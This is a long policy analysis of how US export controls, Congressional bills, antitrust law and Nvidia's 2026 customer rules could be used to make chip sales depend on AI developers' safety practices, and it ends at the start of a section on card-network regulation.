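Many of the AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan go straight to buyers in other countries. The foreign direct product rule still lets BIS control them, because it extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. BIS used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. TSMC complied because its factories depend on American machines and software.

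The rule is useful for conditional sales because it covers chips from any designer. If BIS put a condition on Nvidia's exports alone, a foreign laboratory could order chips from a designer outside the United States, but that designer would probably still need TSMC. The rule would stop working only if the buyer found a factory that used no American technology, which China is trying to build. It also doesn't cover chips that TSMC ships to a data centre in Iowa, because those chips are entering the United States.

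### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest the US government came to licensing buyers by their conduct. The rule put most countries in a middle group, between close allies and embargoed states, and gave each a quota of around 50,000 H100 equivalents. Shipments of up to about 1,700 did not count towards the quota. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 35 times one country's quota, so nobody in the middle group could have kept up with the leading developers under the rule's limits.

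A company that wanted more chips could apply to BIS to become an approved buyer, or work with an approved company from a close ally. Approved buyers had to meet security requirements on cybersecurity, the physical protection of data centres, staff vetting and reporting to BIS. These were conditional sales on a large scale, with buyers approved by the government. The requirements would have made chips and model weights harder to steal, and protecting weights was one of the 2023 White House commitments. But an approved buyer could still have trained a dangerous model without testing it.

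Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule, according to *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker 'looks forward' to Trump's return* (Dangor, 2025), and an industry group asked Congress to overturn it if Trump did not. The quotas applied to countries including Mexico, Poland and Switzerland. The head of the Semiconductor Industry Association said the rule handed strategic markets to competitors. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. No buyer had to meet the security requirements, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

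Much of the anger was about the quotas and the ranking of countries. A rule with similar security requirements but no quotas might have faced less resistance, though Nvidia would still have had to turn away buyers that didn't meet the requirements. The May announcement did not cover the separate rule on chip factories.

### The draft of March 2026

Ten months later the Commerce Department was considering a new worldwide system. Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators. Alper and Nellis described the draft for Reuters that March. Its terms depended on the size of the installation:

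| Chips | Possible terms |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 1,000 | No licence if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that prevents linking them into a cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Visits from US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees, from the buyer's country |

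The terms for small buyers are the most relevant to AI safety. A company that cannot link its chips into a cluster cannot use them together to train a large model, so nobody has to judge whether the company is responsible. The exporter would also have had to keep monitoring chips it had already sold.

The draft's conditions for the largest buyers, which might train a frontier model, were about money and diplomacy. An order of 200,000 chips at about $30,000 each is worth some $6 billion, and Washington would have had ample leverage to ask for something in return, such as safety tests. Instead, the Commerce Department said it would follow the model of its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the rule could help prevent chip diversion,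 but he thought its worldwide reach suggested that officials wanted bargaining power over allies more than security.

The draft appears to have gone no further. Bloomberg Law had warned that officials might change it substantially or shelve it, and the export bills that reached Congress in December 2026 do not include its investment terms.

### The 15 and 25 percent shares

The Trump administration reversed its H20 ban in July 2025, and the deal for 15 percent of the revenue from China followed in August. My Central Oregon's *What to know about the Trump administration's deal with AI chipmakers*, a report from ABC News, said the deal had little or no precedent. It was also legally awkward, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge a fee for a licence application. This may be why the government never put the deal into a regulation.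 Nvidia sold very little under the licences, so the government had hardly any revenue to collect.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, to China in return for a 25 percent share of the sales. The Commerce Department would vet the customers, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits, according to Communicate Online. This time officials found a way to collect the money. H200s bound for China would first come from Taiwan to the United States for testing, and from January 2026 the government charged a 25 percent import tariff on them.

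These sales also amounted to little. By March, American national security requirements were holding up shipments, and Alper and Nellis reported that the requirements might deter China from buying at all. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that Beijing was meanwhile warning its companies not to buy American chips. By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia was still selling less advanced chips there, worth $2.4 billion in the latest quarter.

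Neither share depended on how the Chinese customer developed AI. In theory a government could take a smaller share of sales to customers that passed safety tests, but nobody in Washington appears to have proposed this.

### American customers

Over two-thirds of Nvidia's revenue comes from customers with headquarters in the United States. Export law depends on where a chip goes, so it covers only some of those sales. BIS can set terms if Microsoft puts Nvidia chips in a data centre in Norway, because the chips are exported, but not if Microsoft puts them in Virginia, because that needs no export licence. An American developer can therefore avoid a condition on exports by training its models at home, as the leading ones mostly do already.

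BIS could get round part of this problem by using the large American cloud providers' wish for data centres abroad. It could license those data centres only if the providers accepted safety terms for their whole business. The Diffusion Rule would similarly have required American companies with the broadest kind of approval to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. But this method would give BIS no leverage over a company willing to build only in the United States, and it would reach OpenAI or Anthropic only if their cloud providers passed the terms on.

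Import law affects domestic sales more directly, because most of the chips come from Taiwan. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Trump used it for the January 2026 tariff, which exempted chips for American data centres. A president could limit that exemption to data centres whose tenants accept outside testing. This would be a crude tool, because the duty falls on whoever imports the chip, often a server manufacturer. A court might also question how a developer's tests relate to the threat from imports.

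The government is also a customer, though a small one for Nvidia. Two Energy Department supercomputers, Solstice and Equinox, will together use 110,000 Blackwell chips, according to Cyber Daily. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $3.3 billion. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter, so Nvidia would not turn away Meta to keep the order.

Procurement works better on AI developers than on chip firms. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. A later president could add safety testing to these requirements. That would affect only developers that want the government's business, but it would not involve a chip firm.

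The US government has also started buying shares in chip companies. It took about 10 percent of Intel in August 2025, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Nvidia's value passed $4 trillion in 2025, and at that value even a 1 percent stake would cost $40 billion. A "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over particular decisions, would be cheaper and more useful. The government obtained one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of approving the company's sale to a Japanese buyer. It could seek one from a chip firm that needed approval for a merger or wanted a subsidy. However, a veto can only block decisions, and setting conditions on sales would require the firm to adopt a new policy.

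The Defense Production Act of 1950 looks stronger on paper. It lets the president make a company fill orders for national defence before any others, and anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine or up to a year in prison. The president can also control who gets a product in the civilian market, but must first find that it is scarce, that it is essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the market. AI chips might well pass the first two tests during a shortage. The third would be harder to meet, because a president who wanted to keep chips from a careless developer would have to argue that defence needed those chips.

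President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a different part of the Act, its powers to collect information, to require developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The order dealt with safety practices directly, without involving Nvidia, but it only required companies to report. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text. It says companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

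- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, alongside Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. But as in the 2023 commitments, the duties apply to companies that make models. Mascellino describes no duty for Nvidia to check whether a customer has an auditor, or to do anything else as a seller of chips.

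This was a missed chance, because the accord brought Nvidia together with several of the developers that depend most on its chips. They agreed on controls that a seller could check without much expertise. Nvidia can find out whether a customer has appointed an outside auditor, for example, even though it cannot easily tell whether a model is safe. With one more sentence, the accord could have committed Nvidia to supply frontier developers only if they had all four layers. Google could have made the same promise for its TPUs.

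The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Those standards or a later law could still include a clause on sales.

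A firm can legally refuse to sign such an accord, but it may worry about its next licence application. The 15 percent deal suggests that this worry can be enough to make a firm agree. However, courts set constitutional limits on informal threats, and a chip firm that adopts a policy at one administration's request can drop it under the next.

### The bills in Congress

Unlike the other instruments, an act of Congress could regulate chip sales inside the United States. As of December 2026, the chip bills closest to passing are all about China and other rival states.

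Three of these bills are in the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The effort to include them was under way by July, when Beijing denounced it, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle on 3 December by giving his approval. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that he had not backed the bills before. The text negotiators released on 8 December included all three, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on it.

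According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so it could lose substantial revenue. Negotiators softened the maintenance terms so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission.

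The Chip Security Act matters most for conditional sales because it would make sellers responsible for chips after delivery. Senator Tom Cotton's version, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have, within 180 days, a way to verify their location. It would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Officials would then study stronger features, which they could make compulsory within two years.

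A House committee loosened the bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a forum post by a reader with no legal training, quotes the new text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". This could be software, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's premises. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand, and that nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason. The criticism is fair, although the Commerce Department could choose unannounced audits when it writes the rules.

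Cost is a weak objection to the bill. CSIS cites estimates of under $1 million for a firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers that would check locations. It is more concerned that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to the US government. The paper also describes critics who argue that a chip's location reveals little about its use, since a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Location also reveals little about safety, because a developer can train a dangerous model in the data centre where its chips are supposed to be. Still, a seller that had to audit its customers' premises would have staff and contracts that could help it carry out a later safety rule.

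Another gap is that existing controls restrict the sale of chips but mostly not their rental, so a Chinese company can train a model on chips in somebody else's data centre. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to such rentals. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act now also contains language on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) describes a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Power over rentals would be valuable for the proposal, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, but these bills are about foreign users and both companies are American.

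The GAIN AI Act would have applied to domestic sales, requiring chipmakers to give American companies priority before selling advanced chips to China and other adversaries. Spiegelstuff (2025), a blog that reposts news reports, recorded in December that Congress had removed it from that year's defence bill. Nvidia had lobbied against the act with White House backing, and Senator Jim Banks later said the company had spent $5 million on the effort.

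The GAIN AI Act's method could suit a safety rule, though the bill itself had nothing to do with safety. A law could require chip firms to serve developers that accept outside testing before those that do not. While chips are scarce, a worse place in the queue would be a real penalty. Nvidia's resistance to the bill suggests that the firm would fight such a law too.

### Competition law as a threat

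Governments can also press Nvidia through competition authorities, because its dominance makes it a target for them. In 2024, journalists reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers and penalised customers that also bought from its rivals. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit and denied having received a subpoena. The department had filed no public complaint by the end of 2025.

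An open inquiry can make a company more cooperative even if no case follows. China has used this kind of pressure on Nvidia. In 2020 it approved Nvidia's purchase of the network company Mellanox on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, during trade talks with Washington, Chinese regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law. By then, American export law barred Nvidia from supplying many of the products Chinese customers wanted.

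A US antitrust settlement would be poorly suited to imposing a safety condition. When the Justice Department settles a civil antitrust case, a judge has to approve the terms and would expect them to repair some harm to competition, which testing models for biological dangers doesn't do. A successful case would also tend to weaken the market power that the proposal relies on, since the obvious remedy is to make it easier for customers to leave Nvidia.

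### Competition law as an obstacle

A dominant firm that refuses to supply a customer may break the law, though American courts are fairly lenient about such refusals. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a company that is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly may choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. A published safety condition fits that description well. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court said that a monopolist has a duty to deal with rivals only in narrow circumstances. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company gave up short-term income to end a profitable arrangement with a smaller competitor.

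Nvidia would run the greatest risk with customers that are also competitors, such as Google. If Nvidia cut off Google for missing a safety deadline but kept supplying a careless start-up, Google could argue that safety was a pretext. Nvidia would run much less risk if it applied the same written condition to every customer and let an outside body decide who had met it.

Chip firms face far more legal risk when they act together. If Nvidia and AMD agreed to refuse the same developers, a court could treat the agreement as a group boycott, and a good motive would not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A clause in the White House accord that denied chips to non-signatories would carry a similar risk, because established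 developers would be agreeing to keep chips from new competitors.

The government can remove most of this antitrust risk. If a regulation requires each firm to impose the condition, the firms don't need to agree with one another. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow one have a defence against antitrust claims. Such agreements may be the most practical way to use the Act for this proposal.

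European law is stricter. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant firm from abusing its position, and its examples of abuse include making a contract depend on extra obligations unrelated to the contract's subject. A developer could argue that how it tests a model is unrelated to buying a processor. The EU's top court held in *United Brands* (1978) that a dominant firm may not cut off a long-standing customer whose orders are normal. The rules are looser for a customer the firm has never supplied. In *Bronner* (1998), the court required a dominant firm to give a competitor access only if the competitor could not do without it, refusal would eliminate competition and the firm had no objective justification for refusing.

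Safety may not count as a justification if the firm acts on its own. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, restricted customers who used other companies' nails and argued that those nails were dangerous. In 1991 an EU court answered that public authorities enforce product safety and that a dominant company should not take over the job. A chip firm that refused to sell to a European developer at the US government's informal request could expect the same answer. It would have a much better defence if EU law required the condition. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, about $21.6 billion for Nvidia, so Nvidia would have good reason to want such a law in place before it set the condition.

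## What happened when Washington pressed Nvidia over its customers in 2026?

In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began limiting how much of their business cloud providers could do with Chinese companies. By the end of the month it had announced that many of them would also have to use software that shows where their chips are. Nvidia wanted to convince Washington that its chips were not helping China, not to make AI safer. But this is the closest case to the proposal, because a dominant chip firm set terms for what customers around the world could do with its chips.

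### How Nvidia sold before

Nvidia's accounts revealed little about where its chips went. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it billed 18 percent of its revenue, more than $23 billion, to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2 percent there. Nvidia explained in its annual report that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices and that the products almost always go elsewhere. Many multinationals do this, so the gap is not evidence of smuggling. But a company could pay for chips in one country, install them in a second and rent them to a user in a third, and US export law mostly applied to where the chips were installed.

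The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips that nobody could legally ship to China, then rent them to a Chinese developer.

Chinese developers came to depend on such rentals, while smugglers brought chips into the country. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that remotely accessed and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

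In January 2026 BIS tried a narrow remedy, a rule in the Federal Register that let it license some chip sales to China if, among other things, the buyer screened its remote users to keep out unauthorised ones. The rule also capped shipments of a product to China at half of what the seller shipped to American users. But few sales took place under these licences, and the rule did nothing about data centres in Malaysia or Singapore.

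### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud provider based in Singapore, caused Nvidia more trouble than any other customer. Grunewald describes it as nominally Singaporean with deep ties to China. It bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which made it one of Nvidia's biggest customers in South-East Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. The higher figure may include orders that Nvidia never delivered.

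American officials were worried about Megaspeed renting chips in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, which was apparently legal under the 2009 BIS opinion. Investigators also suspected Megaspeed of physically moving chips to China without a licence, which would have been a crime, but no court has ruled on this.

Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). At about $30,000 a chip, that would buy as many as 26,000 accelerators. The chips may have come from earlier orders still on their way, or from server makers and resellers. Either way, Nvidia's refusal to sell did not stop the supply. A safety condition would face the same problem if a developer Nvidia turned away could still buy from somebody else.

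Other smuggling cases show how a buyer can hide. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into China. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that some of the end users were institutions on Washington's blacklist.

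### The 51 percent rule

On 3 November 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had told its data-centre partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies (summarised in Stan 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia had never imposed such a restriction before. It communicated the rule only orally, through its sales force and regional teams. The rule applied to new contracts but not existing ones.

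Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. It said that America could not win the AI race unless its AI infrastructure "wins worldwide", and that US policy encourages cloud providers to build on American technology. A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry said she was not aware of the report but hoped companies from every country would get fair treatment.

No published law required the quota, but Nvidia probably expected new regulation. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January, and about a week after the *Financial Times* story, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were finishing a rule on the same subject. Nvidia may have hoped the quota would make a stricter rule unnecessary, or wanted to prepare its customers for one.

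An oral rule has advantages for Nvidia, which could adjust it for each customer and would leave little on paper for a court or a foreign competition authority to examine. But a cloud provider that had built its business on Chinese demand would have to find other customers before it could sign a new contract, and it couldn't show its lenders exactly what Nvidia wanted. Outsiders couldn't check whether the sales teams treated all customers alike. If Nvidia ever set a safety condition orally, neither the public nor the developers would know what it required.

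The quota was also weaker than it sounds. Suppose a provider rents 6,000 chips to Chinese companies and 4,000 to others. It could comply by adding about 2,250 chips for non-Chinese customers, without cutting the 6,000. A large provider could meet the quota and still rent tens of thousands of chips to Chinese developers.

Demand in China was strong enough to make providers look for ways round the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips was selling for $2.8 million on the black market. Abroad it reportedly cost about $600,000, so a smuggler could make up to $2.2 million per rack before expenses. If the fine for a rack were twice the black-market price, or $5.6 million, a smuggler who cared only about money would stop only when the chance of paying it reached about 40 percent. Prison sentences and the loss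 of future supplies add to the deterrent, but the price gap helps explain why people keep trying.

### The inquiry into Nvidia's sales

Nvidia soon had to answer questions about its own conduct. On 8 November it opened an investigation into Jensen Huang, its chief executive, after he admitted to a relationship with a senior Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspected of being a Chinese spy. Investigators wanted to know whether the relationship had affected sales to Megaspeed. According to Dennis, Huang left the company on 12 November and returned as president and chief executive on 23 November.

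Grunewald describes an earlier episode that is more relevant to the proposal. When Singapore authorities detained the Megaspeed executive, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed and asked what was going on. The Justice Department later took over the investigation. This does not prove that Nvidia interfered, but it illustrates a conflict of interest that would also arise with safety rules, because a seller that earns billions of dollars from a customer has little reason to look hard for proof that the customer is breaking the rules.

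### The rule of 16 November

Four days after Huang's departure, BIS released a 132-page rule on remote access. It was an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual consultation. The rule came into force on 19 November, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

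The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its remote-access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency rarely says that about its own regulation, and it suggests that the White House had taken charge of the issue.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls the chips inside rented computers but leaves the renting itself mostly alone. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will supply "significant" computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.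 A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The rule requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers. Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Nvidia therefore can't protect itself by not asking a cloud provider who its tenants are.

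The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, which would cost about $23 million at $30,000 each.

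That is tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands or millions of H100 equivalents that the leading American developers use, but it is enough to train a capable model slowly. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on chips that match the H100's speed at arithmetic. With 760 such chips, the same training would take about five months.

The table compares the threshold with Nvidia's quota. It assumes that a provider has all its chips at one site and earns the same from each.

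| Provider's chips (H100 equivalents) | Most it could rent to Chinese customers under the 51 percent rule | Most it could rent to them without a BIS licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 490 | 760 |
| 10,000 | 4,900 | 760 |
| 100,000 | 49,000 | 760 |

Nvidia's quota was stricter than the government's rule for providers with fewer than about 1,550 chips, but for a provider with 100,000 chips, the government's limit was more than 60 times lower. Large providers matter most because only they can rent out enough chips for a frontier training run, and Nvidia's quota was far too lenient on them to achieve what Washington wanted.

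BIS tried to stop providers from dividing a large cluster into small ones. The threshold applies to the total across "linked data centres", which share resources and balance workloads as one system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS might count them together, and whether to keep Chinese customers on separate systems. A provider with ten separate sites could presumably rent out 760 chips at each. Training a single model across them would be harder, though researchers are getting better at it.

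The rule continues to apply after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents more than the threshold to Chinese customers, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it did not buy the chips from the original exporter. Data centres that already had such tenants when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't get one "face future export restrictions".

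BIS was relying on computing companies' need to keep buying chips. It would struggle to switch off a data centre in Malaysia, but it can keep the next generation of chips out. A safety rule could use the same threat against developers that already own plenty of chips.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Companies with American parents are exempt if BIS receives certain reports. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. In the same document, it formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced.

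The licence requirement for remote access does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products and posts. To use this exemption, a data centre has to know what its tenant is doing with the chips as well as where the tenant comes from. The exemption is relevant to the proposal because it is the closest the rule comes to a condition on how customers use computing power, although a recommender system is easier to identify than a carefully tested model.

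### Nvidia's programme of 30 November

Two weeks after BIS published the rule, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its compliance programmes. The main change was that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a software tool it had introduced in 2025. The tool lets a customer verify the identity and location of its Nvidia products for BIS audits. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

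Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time. Even if each were as powerful as two and a half H100s, they would provide less than a tenth of the computing power Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The new requirement will raise the total, but it leaves out American cloud providers and buyers that aren't cloud companies, so a smuggler could order through an electronics firm or a university.

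Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to confirm that its products were still where they should be. It said it was applying the new remote-access rules worldwide, but this mostly restated the law, since BIS had written the rule to cover data centres in any foreign country. Nvidia created a chief compliance officer post, reporting to the chief executive and the board, and appointed a vice president to lead a national security team. Its chief security officer would also report directly to Huang, and the board had already formed a committee to oversee export controls.

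Perhaps Nvidia's most surprising promise was to support efforts in Congress to write the remote-access rules into law. It had fought the AI Diffusion Rule and the GAIN AI Act, but both would have limited its sales when it was in a much stronger position. A law would also bind AMD and Nvidia's other rivals.

### Huang before the Senate

On 3 December Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Its chair, the Republican Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve all documents on the matter and asked whether companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of risking national security to raise Nvidia's profits. Scott approved the three chip bills for the annual defence bill the same day.

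In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" because the problem was too complex. He called for industry and government to work together. He had sounded much more confident in May 2025, when he said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted.

Huang said that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or planning to. He added that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, and that he had never given the Megaspeed executive confidential information. His statements about past sales describe what he and Nvidia believed, but leave open how hard Nvidia had looked. That matters because the law also covers what a seller deliberately avoided learning.

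His claim that no company can stop smuggling alone is probably true, though it is also convenient for Nvidia because it spreads the blame. Nvidia can't search a warehouse without permission, obtain a stranger's bank records or arrest anyone, and its products pass through many other companies before they reach a user. But Nvidia could have done more by itself. It had Fleet Intelligence for about a year before it required any cloud provider to use it.

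### Dummy servers

Five days after the hearing, the Justice Department charged the chief executive of a Chinese electronics company with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that prosecutors linked his company to Megaspeed and the Chinese military. They say he used his companies to conceal that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. The defendants have not yet stood trial.

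Prosecutors also say that the conspirators kept "non-working, physical replicas" of servers to show to American inspectors after the real ones had left for China. If so, an inspector could count the right number of servers in the right building and not realise that the real ones were gone, which is a serious weakness in Nvidia's plan to rely on site visits. Fleet Intelligence should be harder to fool, since a replica with no working chip can't run software. But it would help only if the front company had to install the software and Nvidia followed up quickly when a real chip stopped reporting.

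A smuggler has to build a convincing server to deceive an inspector, but an AI developer could deceive a safety inspector more easily, just by presenting a well-behaved model while training another one elsewhere.

### From nationality to safety

Nvidia changed its terms quickly. The announcement about Fleet Intelligence came 27 days after the *Financial Times* report, and the company needed no new factory, product or treaty. Supporters of conditional sales can fairly say that a dominant chip firm can set rules for customers in many countries within weeks.

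However, Nvidia did so only under heavy pressure, including a criminal investigation into a major customer, a Senate hearing, three hostile bills and a crisis over its chief executive. Much of that pressure came from a spy scandal, and a government can't count on a similar scandal the next time it wants a rule. Both American parties also wanted to keep chips from the Chinese military. They agree much less about how strictly to regulate American AI developers, so Nvidia would have less to fear if it resisted a safety condition.

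The new terms also fell on Nvidia's weaker customers, such as young cloud companies in Malaysia, which need Nvidia far more than it needs them. Amazon and Microsoft did not have to install Fleet Intelligence, and neither that requirement nor the quota affected how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains its models. The case therefore offers no evidence about whether Nvidia could impose terms on the companies that supply the leading developers.

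The remote-access rule is more encouraging because it dealt with a problem that had made the proposal look impractical, which is that Nvidia often has no contract with the developer that uses its chips. BIS made the exporter responsible for knowing who the data centre's tenants were, and made the data centre responsible if they changed. A government could use the same arrangement to require large tenants to have an outside auditor. It could also borrow the idea of a computing-power threshold to exempt hospitals and small companies.

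Checking a customer's nationality is much easier than checking its safety, but even nationality checks have gone badly. Records show where a company has its headquarters and who its parent is, provided nobody has lied, yet Nvidia still sold billions of dollars' worth of servers to a customer that it later cut off. Deciding whether a developer has tested its models well also takes some judgement, and Nvidia has no experience of making such decisions.

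Like earlier export controls, the November rules gave Chinese developers reasons to find a smuggler, hide behind a front company or buy from Huawei, but no reason to test their models more carefully. BIS reviews licence applications for remote access case by case and could in principle approve a tenant that accepted safety tests, but it has announced no such policy.

Nobody yet knows whether the November measures reduced China's access to computing power. The quota did not affect existing contracts, and providers with Chinese tenants could keep serving them without a licence until February. The number that apply for licences by then will be an early sign of how seriously providers take the threat of losing future chips. The black-market price will be harder to interpret, because a rise could mean either that smugglers are struggling to get chips or that Chinese developers who can no longer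 rent chips abroad are bidding for smuggled ones.

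## What happened when regulators worked through banks and card networks?

Visa and Mastercard carry most of the world's card payments outside China, and almost every business that sells online needs both, so a merchant that loses access to them starts losing income the same day. Officials and campaigners have used this dependence for more than a decade to change how merchants behave. Subpoenas, congressional reports, court rulings and company statements document these efforts in much more detail than is available for chips.

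A card network rarely deals with a merchant directly. It writes rules for its member banks, and one of those banks, called the acquirer, opens the merchant's account. A rule therefore has to pass through the bank, and often through a payment processor such as Stripe, to reach the merchant, much as a safety rule from Nvidia would have to pass through a server maker and a cloud provider to reach an AI developer.

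### Pornhub loses its card payments

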